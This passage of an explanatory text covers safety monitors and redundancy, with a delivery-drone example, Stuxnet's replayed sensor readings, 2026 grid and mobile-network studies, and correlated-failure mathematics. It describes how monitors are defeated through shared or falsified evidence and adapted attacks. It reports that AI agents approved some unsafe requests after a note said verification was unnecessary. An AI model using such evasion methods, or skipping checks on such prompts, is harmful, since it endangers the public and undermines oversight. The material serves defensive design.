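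A common precaution is to update one copy first and wait before updating the other. This catches an update that fails within hours or days, but waiting a few weeks would not have helped here. Keeping the 2018 version as the backup might have helped, though it might not have supported the new airspace. A more practical separation would have been an independent review of what the rewrite removed, with tests of both versions on nonsensical routes. Replaying past traffic would probably have missed the difference, since the trigger had never occurred.

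Maintenance arrangements can also leave one machine dependent on another during recovery. NATS found that only one of the system's two servers had a database, so the other could not complete its start-up checks if staff started it first. This dependence was not apparent while both servers were running.

### A dependency check for the drone

An inspector can look for these links by listing everything the monitor needs to stop the drone: an input, working code, a powered computer, a path to the motors, and unaltered settings. For each item, the inspector asks whether a fault in the planner, or a person with access to the planner, could take it away.

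Suppose the check of the first version of the delivery drone gives these results:

| Question | Finding | Change that cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| Can one input stop both programs? | Yes. Both use the same library to read position messages, and a malformed message crashes it. | Give the monitor its own message reader, and land if valid messages stop arriving. |
| Does the monitor keep running if the planner's computer fails? | No. They share the computer and its power supply. | Give the monitor its own processor and battery. |
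| Can the monitor act without the planner's software? | No. The planner's software passes the landing command to the motors. | Connect the monitor to a separate landing controller. |
| Can someone with access to the planner change the monitor? | Yes. One maintenance login covers both. | Use separate logins, and require a physical switch on the drone for changes to the monitor. |
| Can one update alter both? | Yes. A single download replaces both programs and the boundary map. | Release and test monitor updates separately. |

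The monitor's path to the motors is easy to overlook. A monitor on its own computer may detect every crossing and still fail to land the drone if its command has to pass through the software that has just crashed.

The check covers faults and access, but not whether the position is true or whether training has taught the planner to avoid setting off the monitor.

The inspector should then test the answers on a tethered drone. The tests include stopping the planner, cutting power to its computer, and sending the malformed message, and the monitor should still be able to land the drone after each of these. The inspector should also try to change the boundary with the planner's login, and this attempt should fail. The inspector should repeat the tests after every update, including updates that nobody expects to affect the monitor.

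## What if the monitor relies on the same evidence as the system?

Suppose the drone's operator makes every change in that table. The monitor now has its own computer, battery, message reader, login and path to the motors, but it still gets its position from the same receiver as the planner. A false satellite signal from a rooftop transmitter can therefore make both programs place the drone inside the boundary while it flies out over a crowd.

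This is a *shared-evidence failure*, in which a correctly working monitor approves a dangerous action because it relies on the same false information as the controller. Neither program has a fault that a test could find, and their agreement adds no assurance because both use the same evidence. The same failure occurs without an attacker if someone enters the boundary incorrectly in a map that both programs use.

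### Stuxnet's replayed readings

Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz ran thousands of fragile centrifuges, with a protection system that isolated failing ones and released excess gas pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs how an early version of the malware Stuxnet attacked this system from inside its controllers.

The malicious code sat between the sensors and the protection program. It waited for the plant to reach a steady state, which could take about 30 days according to *Stuxnet 0.5* by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues. It then recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves so that gas could enter the centrifuges but not leave. The protection program kept running, but it relied on the replayed readings, as did the alarms and the operators' screens.

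The attack code supplied false readings and also cut the protection program off from the valves, so true readings alone would not have saved the centrifuges. A separate protection system would have needed its own pressure sensors and its own way to release the gas.

Langner found that Stuxnet's later and better-known attack, which changed the centrifuges' speed, did not replay readings as the earlier one had, although many accounts say it did. The later code suspended the control program, so any screen that took speeds from the controller would have shown the last normal values. If staff had taken off their ear protection, they might still have heard the machines slow from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120 and speed up again. The sound was evidence that did not pass through the controller. How much damage either attack did is uncertain, and McDonald and colleagues call the success of the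 early version unclear.

### A power-grid monitor with false data

Two preprints from 2026 examine shared evidence more systematically, one in a simulated power grid and the other in a mathematical model of a mobile network. Neither author tested the results on an operating network.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) studied local grids with many solar panels. Panels raise the voltage where they feed in power, so the grid operator caps their output. A controller, such as an AI agent, may ask to raise the caps. A monitor, called a gate, blocks the request unless a computer model of the grid predicts that no voltage will rise more than 5% above its nominal value.

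The operator cannot measure the voltage everywhere, so software estimates it from a few grid sensors, the solar units' reports, demand forecasts and records of how the network is wired. The agent and the gate both use this estimate. Xia's attacker controls the solar units' reports and knows the operator's model and measurements, but cannot alter the grid sensors or the customers' smart meters.

Operators use bad-data detection, which compares each measurement with a value fitted to all the measurements together. It works poorly when few other measurements provide information about the same quantity. For a typical solar power report in Xia's grid, a false change moved the fitted value by 99% of that change, leaving a visible disagreement of only 1%. The attacker could therefore move the estimate a long way without setting off an alarm.

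The experiment used a standard test network with 123 connection points, to which Xia added 26 solar systems. A "true" version of the grid, hidden from the gates, determined whether each of 1,654 requests was safe. All the requests were close to the safety limit. Safe requests would bring the highest voltage to between 4% and 4.95% above nominal, and unsafe ones to between 5.05% and 6.5%. Some requests came with false solar data, some with mistaken records and some with neither.

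Several gates evaluated the same requests. One group ran the ordinary check and then read four smart meters at the places where the model predicted the largest voltage rise. The table shows the gates' approvals of the 147 unsafe requests when all the solar units sent false data, and their rejections of safe requests when no data were false.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without attack |
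|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence, with bad-data detection | 95% | 3% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| The same, with a safety margin of 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Shared evidence, plus a second reading of the solar units' voltages | 94% | 3% |
| Smart meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
| Smart meters, used to recalculate the final voltage | 3.2% | 21% |
| The same, plus a small trial increase in output | 3.1% | 22% |

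Without an attack, the gate that used the same evidence as the system was accurate and approved only 3% of unsafe requests. Stricter margins did not protect it from attack, because an attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Querying the solar units again did not help either, because the attacker also controlled the second response.

The figure of 3.1% has a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%, so chance does not explain the advantage over shared evidence. To achieve this, the gate rejected 22% of safe requests and passed them to a human operator. It should reject a smaller share in ordinary use, because every safe request in the test lay within 1% of the limit and most rejections were very close to it. Without the trial increase, the gate rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit but only 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% away.

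### Three rules for using separate evidence

The table also shows that the same four meters can be nearly useless or highly effective, depending on how the gate uses them. Xia draws three design rules from the experiments.

The gate should check the safety claim rather than the estimate. Suppose the false estimate puts the voltage at 102.8% of nominal, a smart meter reads 103.2%, and the model predicts a rise of 2 percentage points. The meters have a typical error of about 0.3%, so the disagreement is too small to raise an alarm. But if the gate adds the predicted rise to the meter reading, it gets 105.2%, which is over the limit, and rejects the request. Using the estimate would have given 104.8%, just under the limit.

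Adding the meter readings to the estimate's other inputs also works badly, because the false solar reports outweigh them. In Xia's test, the four readings removed only about a sixth of the false shift. When both gates were set to reject similar shares of safe requests, the gate that blended the readings into the estimate approved 32% of unsafe requests, compared with 8% for the gate that recalculated the voltage from them. Giving the solar reports much less weight closed most of this gap, but the designer then has to know in advance which reports to distrust.

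**A gate should use quantities the attacker cannot change to choose its checks and predict an action's effect.** When the gate picked its meters by estimated voltage instead of predicted rise, the attacker could make the most endangered place look unimportant, and unsafe approvals rose from 3.2% to 15%.

**A trial increase can help when the records may be wrong.** The gate can apply a quarter or a half of the requested increase and compare the change at the meters with the predicted change. This added almost nothing against false solar data, but it helped when the records put a solar unit on the wrong one of the grid's three phases. With such errors, the gate that relied on the same evidence as the system approved 42% of unsafe requests. Recalculating from the meters reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial increase reduced it to 12%.

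The smart meters were separate from the solar reports, but they did less well here because the operator identifies each meter's phase from the same wiring records. Xia uses *provenance* to mean the sources and records that a piece of evidence depends on, and evidence helps only against corruption of something outside its provenance.

### Attacks adapted to each gate

These results came from attacks designed to fool the gate that relied on shared evidence. The other gates looked weaker once the attacker took them into account, as with the image classifiers.

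Xia let the attacker choose from 18 candidate attacks for each gate and tested the choices on 143 new unsafe requests. One kind of attack defeated nearly every gate. It made the solar units report that they were already producing close to their maximum, so the model predicted that higher caps would add little power. One gate added this falsely small rise to a true meter reading and approved 87% of the unsafe requests. The gate that blended the meters into its estimate approved 98%.

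The correction was to calculate the rise from the caps the operator had set, not from the output the units reported. With this change in both gates, adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests past the gate with separate evidence and 78% past the blending gate. The 78% is not comparable with the earlier 95%, which came from a different gate that used no smart meters. Most of the remaining misses were small. The gate with separate evidence approved 1.7% of the 39 requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%.

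An attacker might achieve more than the 20% with a different search, because Xia's attacker searched only a short list of attacks, within fixed bounds, on one simulated network.

Xia also tested three AI models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, as the agents making the requests. When they had access to the smart meters, they usually checked them without being told to, and none of their decisions under false data caused a violation. When Xia added a note saying that verification was unnecessary, Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests and Sonnet approved one. The gate, which ran outside the agents and did not receive the note, blocked all three. In a further test, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate and nearly always did. Making its approval compulsory did not reduce violations, because almost all the remaining violations came from dangerous requests that the gate had approved.

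### How many false sensors can a monitor tolerate?

Xia assumed that the attacker could not reach the smart meters. Often a designer knows only that an attacker can corrupt some of the sensors, not which ones. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) derived how much evidence a monitor needs in that case. In run-time assurance, a simple, verified monitor switches control from an unverified controller to a verified fallback. In Al-Eryani's example, a learned controller balances load between the cells of a mobile network, and much of the monitor's data comes from customers' phones.

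Let q be the number of measurement channels an attacker can corrupt. (A measurement channel is one stream of readings, not a complete path from input to action.) The monitor can guarantee safety, without interrupting a system that is still well inside its limits, if and only if

- the safety-relevant output remains determinable after the removal of any 2q measurement channels.

The safety-relevant output is the quantity used to judge whether the system is safe, such as the drone's distance from the boundary. It is "determinable" if the monitor can calculate it from the remaining readings over time and a model of how the system moves, even if no sensor measures it directly.

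The simplest case is one quantity that every sensor measures directly, with q = 1. Suppose the drone has two position sensors. Sensor A puts it 40 metres inside the boundary and sensor B puts it 5 metres outside. There are two possible explanations:

- The drone is inside, and the attacker has corrupted B.
- The drone is outside, and the attacker has corrupted A.

Both produce the same readings, so no program can tell them apart. The condition also fails, because removing two sensors leaves none.

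If a third sensor, C, also puts the drone 40 metres inside, the true position can be determined. At most one sensor is false, so at least two are correct and must agree. Only "40 metres inside" is reported by two sensors, so it must be true. The condition holds because removing any two of the three sensors leaves one, which is enough to determine the position.

The number is 2q instead of q because the monitor must consider every possible set of false sensors. If the attacker corrupts one of two sensors, the monitor must allow for either one being false. Tolerating q false sensors requires 2q + 1 direct measurements of the same quantity, so one false sensor requires three measurements and two require five. If the attacker can corrupt two of three sensors, the false pair can outvote the true one.

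The exact result rests on several assumptions:

- The readings contain no random noise, and the monitor reacts without delay.
- The attacker corrupts the same q channels throughout, with any values, but cannot change the system that the monitor's linear model describes.
- The monitor switches only after the system has left a set trigger zone, from which the fallback can still recover.
- The attacker can steer the system into the dangerous state that the false readings conceal. Only the "only if" half of the result needs this.

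Al-Eryani also covers readings with limited noise. Suppose each of the drone's correct sensors is accurate to within 3 metres. If a position is within 3 metres of the readings from two of the three sensors, at least one of those two sensors is correct, so the position is within 6 metres of the drone's true position. A monitor that orders a landing whenever any such position is outside the boundary will never miss a crossing, and it will land the drone needlessly only within 6 metres of the boundary.

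With two sensors, the monitor can be equally cautious by landing the drone whenever either sensor shows it outside the boundary. An attacker who falsifies one sensor then cannot hide a crossing, but can force a landing at any time. Al-Eryani shows that when the condition fails, the monitor can stay safe only by giving the attacker some control over when the fallback takes over. That may be acceptable for a network that falls back to a simpler way of sharing load, but it is less attractive for a drone above a motorway.

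A designer can also meet the condition by protecting a few sensors instead of adding many. Al-Eryani modelled a ring of six cells with six measurements from phones and a few counters that phones cannot falsify because they are inside the base stations. With two counters, the monitor could tolerate only one false measurement. With three, the counters alone were enough to determine the load in every cell, so all six phone measurements could be false at once. These exact numbers apply only to this small model, and small errors in the model can change them. A version fitted from data, with an error of about 0.14%, wrongly indicated that the two-counter network could tolerate three false measurements.

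Checking that several agents agree also cannot replace protected sensors. Al-Eryani tested a trust score that compared the reports of five agents. It caught an agent whose report was wrong. But when the attacker falsified the data that the agents received, each agent drew the correct conclusion from that data, so the reports matched, and the network left its safe range.

### True reports of a situation the attacker created

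Authenticating every sensor, for example with a digital signature, does not solve the problem. A valid signature shows which device sent a reading and that nobody altered it on the way, but the reading may still not describe the condition the monitor is meant to check. If someone holds an ice pack against a boiler's thermometer, the thermometer correctly reports a low temperature and signs the reading while the boiler overheats.

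The false satellite signal works the same way. The rooftop transmitter changes the radio waves at the drone's antenna, and the receiver correctly calculates the position they imply. Signing the receiver's message to the monitor doesn't prevent this, because the position is already wrong when the receiver sends it. Authenticating the satellite signals would make forgery harder, but an attacker might still record genuine signals and rebroadcast them with a delay.

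In other cases the attacker changes the dangerous quantity itself. Al-Eryani's example is an attacker whose phones create real extra load in one cell. Authentication again raises no alarm, since every report is true, but the monitor can detect the danger and act. In a simulation, the monitor switched to the fallback correctly each time. The fallback kept the network safe when the attacker added two sessions per period, but not when the attacker added five, because the load exceeded what it could handle. A stronger fallback might have prevented that failure, but better evidence would not have.

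### Separate evidence for the drone

To protect the drone against false satellite signals, the operator needs position sources that do not depend on satellites. The provenance of each candidate matters more than the number of devices:

| Extra position source | What it depends on | How it could still be wrong together with the satellite receiver |
|---|---|---|
| Second satellite receiver | The same satellite signals | One false signal deceives both. |
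| Ground transmitters | Local radio signals and the transmitters' recorded locations | The transmitters may take their timing from satellites. |
| Camera that matches the ground to stored images | Visibility and a set of images with known locations | The images and the boundary map may contain the same location error. |
| Motion sensors | A known starting point, from which errors grow with time | The satellite receiver may supply the starting point or later corrections. |

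Two satellite receivers therefore count as one measurement channel in Al-Eryani's condition, because one attack corrupts both. A satellite receiver and a set of ground transmitters, the combination NASA tried with Safeguard, count as two. Two channels are enough for a cautious monitor that lands the drone if either source places it outside the permitted area, but not enough to tell which source is wrong when they conflict. Adding a camera makes three, and the monitor can then tolerate one false source. An attacker might also deceive the camera, as researchers have done with self-driving vehicles, but would need a second method.

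The operator might instead decide that no likely attacker could interfere with the ground transmitters. The monitor could then rely on them alone and ignore the satellite receiver. This is simpler, but the drone could fly only within range of the transmitters, and the operator would have to defend the transmitters.

Xia's rules also apply here. Navigation software often blends all its position sources into one estimate, and a strong false satellite signal could pull that estimate towards a false position, so the monitor should compare each source's position with the boundary separately.

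The sources of the monitor's other inputs should also be checked. Safeguard's margin ε, for example, depends on the drone's speed. A drone that loses power at a height of 60 metres falls for about 3.5 seconds, ignoring air resistance. At 15 metres a second, it travels about 52 metres sideways in that time. If a false signal made its speed appear to be 5 metres a second, the monitor would allow a margin of only about 17 metres and cut the motors too late, even if it had the correct position. The monitor could measure speed from a separate source, or always assume the drone's maximum speed and accept a wider margin.

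The fallback needs the same check. Flying home requires a position, so a false signal could lead the drone away even after the monitor had correctly intervened. Landing on the spot requires only the height above the ground, which the drone can measure with its laser.

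## How much protection does a second layer add?

Giving the drone's planner and monitor separate position sources makes it harder for one fault to defeat both, but they can still fail together far more often than multiplying their miss rates suggests. Multiplying is valid only if the layers are statistically independent, so that the second is no more likely to miss a dangerous case the first has missed than any other. If independent layers miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of dangerous cases, both miss a fraction p₁ × p₂, so two layers that each miss 10% would together miss 1%.

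### Adding correlation to the product rule

The *joint miss rate* is the fraction of dangerous cases that every layer lets through. For two layers it equals

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the layers are independent, 1 if they always miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses.

The formula follows from the definition of correlation. Each layer's result is 1 when it misses a case and 0 when it catches it. The covariance of the two results is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂. Dividing this by the product of their standard deviations, √(p₁(1 − p₁)) and √(p₂(1 − p₂)), gives ρ.

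If two layers each miss 10% of cases and their misses have a correlation of ρ = 0.4, the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.4 × √(0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.046, or 4.6%. The second layer then stops just over half of the cases that get past the first, instead of the nine-tenths it would stop if the layers failed independently.

Correlation matters more as the layers improve:

| Miss rate of each layer | Joint miss rate if ρ = 0 | If ρ = 0.05 | If ρ = 0.4 |
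|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 1.5% | 4.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.41% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0051% | 0.040% |

In the last row, a correlation of 0.05 makes joint misses about 50 times as common as the product rule predicts. A designer can estimate the correlation, including for AI safeguards, by running both layers on the same dangerous cases. But if joint misses are rare, the test needs a great many cases to find any.

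### The beta factor

Engineers who work with redundant hardware often describe the same problem with a *beta factor*, written β, which is the share of a channel's failures that strike all the channels at once. If each of two channels fails with probability p, the probability that both fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.001 and β = 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is 9 × 10⁻⁷. The total, 5.1 × 10⁻⁵, is the same as in the table for ρ = 0.05, because β and ρ are almost equal when p is small. The second channel cuts failures by a factor of about 20; if the channels failed independently, the factor would be 1,000. A third identical channel would add almost nothing, since it does not reduce the first term.

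R.G.W. Cherry & Associates' *Common Cause Failures* (2008), a set of training notes on aircraft safety assessment, describes an airliner with three electrical generation channels, each of which failed on about 9.5 × 10⁻⁴ of flights. The product rule predicts a loss of all three on 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ of flights, but service records show that total losses were several hundred times as frequent. Even that rate implies that fewer than 0.1% of a channel's failures coincided with the loss of the other two, so a β of 5% would have been far too pessimistic for these generators.

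The notes give several reasons for such losses. When one generator fails, the others carry more load and become more likely to fail. In one incident, a crew switched off every generation channel because a faulty meter shared by all the channels showed the wrong frequency.

Assessors sometimes set a minimum probability for common-cause failure instead of estimating the share of failures that have a common cause. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, cite a recommended limit of 10⁻⁵ for common-cause failures in UK civil nuclear systems. An assessor is unlikely to accept a smaller probability, even if the designer has calculated one.

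### Why separately written programs fail together

Identical channels share design mistakes, so one remedy is to have several teams write the same program separately. In *N-version programming*, the versions all run at once and a voter takes the majority answer. Its early supporters hoped that teams who never spoke to each other would produce programs that failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this hope fails even if the teams work in perfect isolation. They imagined the whole population of programs that programmers might write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the fraction of those programs that fail on input x, which measures how hard x is. The derivation then takes three steps:

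1. A program picked at random fails on input x with probability θ(x). Averaged over the inputs that occur in use, its failure probability is E[θ].
2. Two programs picked separately both fail on input x with probability θ(x) × θ(x). For any one input, their failures are independent.
3. Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is E[θ²], which equals E[θ]² + Var(θ).

The product rule predicts the term E[θ]². The variance is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

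An invented example from Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, has only five possible inputs:

| Input | How often it occurs | Chance that one program fails on it | Chance that two programs both fail on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.45% | 70% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.05% | 30% | 9% |
| Weighted average | | 0.58% | 0.37% |

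If the failures were independent, the two programs would fail together on 0.0034% of inputs. The true figure is 110 times as high, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64 between their failures.

A majority vote among three programs would do worse here than one program. It would fail on 0.63% of inputs, because most programs are wrong on inputs 3 and 4, so the majority vote is usually wrong on them too.

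Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing regimes. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the probability that both programs fail becomes

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance can be smaller than the variance in the first model. It can even be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other, in which case two versions would fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

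The same reasoning applies to the drone's position sources. Suppose 1% of flights pass between tall buildings and 1% take place in fog. A satellite receiver gives a badly wrong position on half of the flights between tall buildings, and a camera does on half of the flights in fog. Both work well otherwise, so each source fails on 0.5% of flights.

- Two satellite receivers whose errors are independent on any given route fail together on 0.25% of flights, because both find the same routes hard.
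- A receiver and a camera fail together on 0.0025% of flights, exactly as the product rule predicts, if fog is equally common on all routes.
- If fog never forms between the tall buildings, the receiver and the camera never fail together.

These models show which kinds of diversity help, but designers can rarely use them to calculate a number for a particular system. To measure θ for one input, a designer would need to run many separately written programs on it. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that someone with two versions that each fail once in 1,000 uses must measure the pair's failure rate instead of claiming one failure in a million. By their method, showing a rate of 10⁻³ with 99% confidence takes about 4,600 uses without a failure, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ would take about 4.6 million.

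### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the testing would not remove the same mistakes from every version.

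The researchers then ran every version on one million random cases and compared the results with those of a separately tested reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as their individual failure rates would produce if they were independent, and the difference was far too large to be due to chance. Eight versions failed together on two of the cases.

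About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in pure mathematics but can give the wrong answer with rounded numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lay on a straight line by using the angle between them, but forgot that it can be 180 degrees as well as zero. The specification was unambiguous in both cases, and the shared failures occurred across both universities.

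Supporters of N-version programming objected strongly. Algirdas Avizienis, who had promoted the technique at the University of California, Los Angeles, dismissed Knight and Leveson's "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", according to their paper *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. He and his former students argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also thought 200 acceptance tests were too few and said their own experiments had produced different results.

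Knight and Leveson answered that their programs were more reliable than the programs in the critics' experiments for which failure rates had been published. They also pointed out that the critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent, although two programs can fail on the same input because of different faults. Knight and Leveson are one side of the dispute, but they cite a NASA study of 20 programs in which one of the critics took part. That study used a more controlled process and also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent.

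Another criticism is that Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever at least two versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed. The critic argued that a voter could detect such a disagreement and avoid acting on a wrong answer. The reply was that a program that gives no answer has also failed. That is true of a rocket that needs continuous attitude data. But a drone can land when its position sources disagree, so for the drone a detected disagreement is much less dangerous than a shared wrong answer.

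Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that failures are independent for one program of a few hundred lines, and warned that the result might not extend to other programs. They did not claim that diversity is useless.

### Can several ordinary versions beat one good one?

Redundancy greatly reduced failures in the same data. A single version failed on about 0.07% of cases, and a majority vote among three versions failed on about 0.004%. These are averages over every possible choice of versions, and some groups of three did considerably worse than some single versions.

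Hatton argued in 1997 that using several versions of a program can justify the cost even though their failures are correlated. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) summarises his argument, which compares two ways to spend the same effort. A team could write one program with the best available methods, or three programs of ordinary quality whose outputs are put to a vote. Hatton thought the vote would reduce failures by more than the better methods would, and that its advantage would grow as the required reliability rose.

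Littlewood and colleagues tested the second part of this claim on existing data. In the Knight–Leveson data, three versions with a vote failed 19 times less often than a single version. When they removed the worst programs to imitate a better development process, the gain dipped at first but later rose as high as 92 times, which supports Hatton. In the NASA data, the gain ranged from 2 to 64 times, depending on which sensor failures the test simulated. It was smallest in the condition where single versions were most reliable, which is evidence against Hatton. Neither experiment was designed to answer this question, but the conflicting results show that the gain from redundancy does not always increase as quality rises.

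Butler and Finelli add, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. Hatton's argument is therefore a reasonable basis for choosing how to spend a budget, but not for claiming a particular failure rate.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have since made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started to generate many versions from one specification. These versions are not necessarily diverse. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, if one language model wrote the same mistake every time, θ would be 1 on the affected inputs, and additional versions would not help on those inputs.

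### A second channel that may be perfect

A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by making the second channel very simple, not just different. Littlewood and Rushby developed their argument from the example of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in the UK. The plant's main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and either system can shut the reactor down.

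Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the probability of both failing on a demand is at most p_A × p_B:

1. Harm requires both channels to fail. A perfect B never fails, so harm requires A to fail and B to be imperfect.
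2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. The probability of harm is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
4. Whether B contains a flaw does not depend on which demand arrives. Knowing about the flaw therefore says nothing about whether A will fail on a random demand, and the two probabilities can be multiplied.

The fourth step would not work with two complex channels, because a hard input makes both more likely to fail. It works here because the second probability describes B as a whole, not how B performs on a particular input.

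The bound is useful only if someone can justify a small p_B, the probability that B is not perfect, where "perfect" means that B never violates the critical safety requirements. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁴ are credible for simple software with thorough testing and formal proof, though they admit that nobody yet had experience estimating them. A proof that B meets its written specification is good evidence of perfection, but the specification may be wrong.

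Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, and a misunderstanding of what the system must do could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for causes common to both, which makes the bound about C + p_A × p_B. With C = 10⁻⁵, p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Lowering both p_A and p_B to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C.

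They also describe a way to combine claims held with limited confidence, which is to multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is, the doubts add up to 15%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

Littlewood and Rushby considered random demands, but the first step of the proof also holds under attack. If an attacker can make A fail at will, p_A becomes 1 and A adds no protection. The bound is then p_B, so with the figures above it rises from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻².

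However, repeated attempts do not weaken the remaining protection, whereas they would weaken the protection from a filter that misses a fixed share of attacks. If the chance that B has a flaw, p_B, is 1%, then the chance that any attack ever gets past B is at most 1%, no matter how many the attacker tries.

This holds only while B's inputs, settings and platform are intact.

### The drone's failure probabilities

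Suppose the drone's planner chooses a route out of the permitted area on one flight in 1,000, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. The drone then leaves the area on 0.001 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ of flights. If the operator measured the monitor's miss rate on the planner's own errors, this multiplication doesn't assume that the planner and monitor fail independently. If the operator measured the miss rate on randomly simulated flights, the measured rate may be too low, because the planner may make its errors on the same routes where the monitor is more likely to miss them.

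Both programs use the same receiver, which can also develop a fault. If this happens on one flight in 10,000 and always sends the drone out without the monitor detecting it, the probability of an exit rises to about 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. For a fleet making 10,000 flights a year, that is about one exit a year instead of one every ten years. If each flight lasts an hour, the probability is also just over the Civil Aviation Authority's stricter limit of 10⁻⁴ per flight hour.

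The shared receiver now accounts for about 91% of the risk, so work on other parts achieves little:

| Design | Calculation | Probability of leaving the area, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| No shared receiver fault | 0.001 × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Shared receiver | 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared receiver, monitor ten times better | 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared receiver, planner ten times better | 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁴ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁴ |

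None of these figures applies to a flight where an attacker controls the receiver. If the false signal works, the drone leaves the area with probability close to 1.

Giving the monitor its own position source restores some protection, but not the original 10⁻⁵. The attacker can still deceive the planner on every flight, so protection depends on the monitor alone. The monitor's miss rate of one in 100 is an average, not a worst case. The operator would need evidence that the monitor never misses on any route, which is the kind of claim that p_B describes.

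### Does correlation matter against an attacker?

A security engineer might object that correlation is irrelevant here. The value of ρ depends on how often each input occurs in ordinary use, and an attacker does not choose inputs at those rates. Two layers can have zero correlation and still share an input that defeats both. Eckhardt and Lee's model has the same limitation, since it assumes inputs come from a fixed distribution.

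The fog example shows that the objection is partly right. The receiver and the camera fail together on only 0.0025% of flights because fog and tall buildings rarely coincide. An attacker who can influence the route could wait for a foggy day and send the drone between tall buildings. In those conditions, both fail on a quarter of flights. The attacker makes two unrelated weaknesses coincide without changing either device. The combined image detectors described earlier failed in a similar way when researchers searched for one altered image that would pass all three.

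Correlation still affects how much work an attacker has to do. If two layers each miss 10% of attempts, an attacker who guesses blindly needs 69 independent attempts for an even chance of success when the layers are uncorrelated, but only 15 when ρ is 0.4. The advantage of uncorrelated layers shrinks if the attacker can see which layer blocked each attempt and can adjust one part of the attack without disturbing the other. Beating each layer would then take about ten attempts on average, or 20 in total, instead of 100 to beat both at once.

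Two layers' failures may have a low correlation only because their weak points seldom coincide in ordinary use, and an attacker may then be able to make them coincide. If the layers use separate inputs and platforms, the attacker has to compromise both at the same time. For the drone with a receiver and a camera, the attacker would have to send the false satellite signal during fog or while also deceiving the camera. If the monitor lands the drone whenever the two positions differ, the attacker would also have to make the false positions agree.

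## How do aircraft keep one fault from defeating every channel?

Makers of large passenger aircraft must show that no single fault can cause a crash, and a shared cause that stops several channels counts as one fault. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets this requirement in section 25.1309 of its airworthiness standards. The current wording comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024 and applies to companies seeking to certify new aircraft types.

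### The requirement for catastrophic failures

A failure condition is catastrophic if it would kill more than one person, usually with the loss of the aircraft. It has to pass two tests:

- It must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody expects it to happen during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type.
- It "must not result from a single failure".

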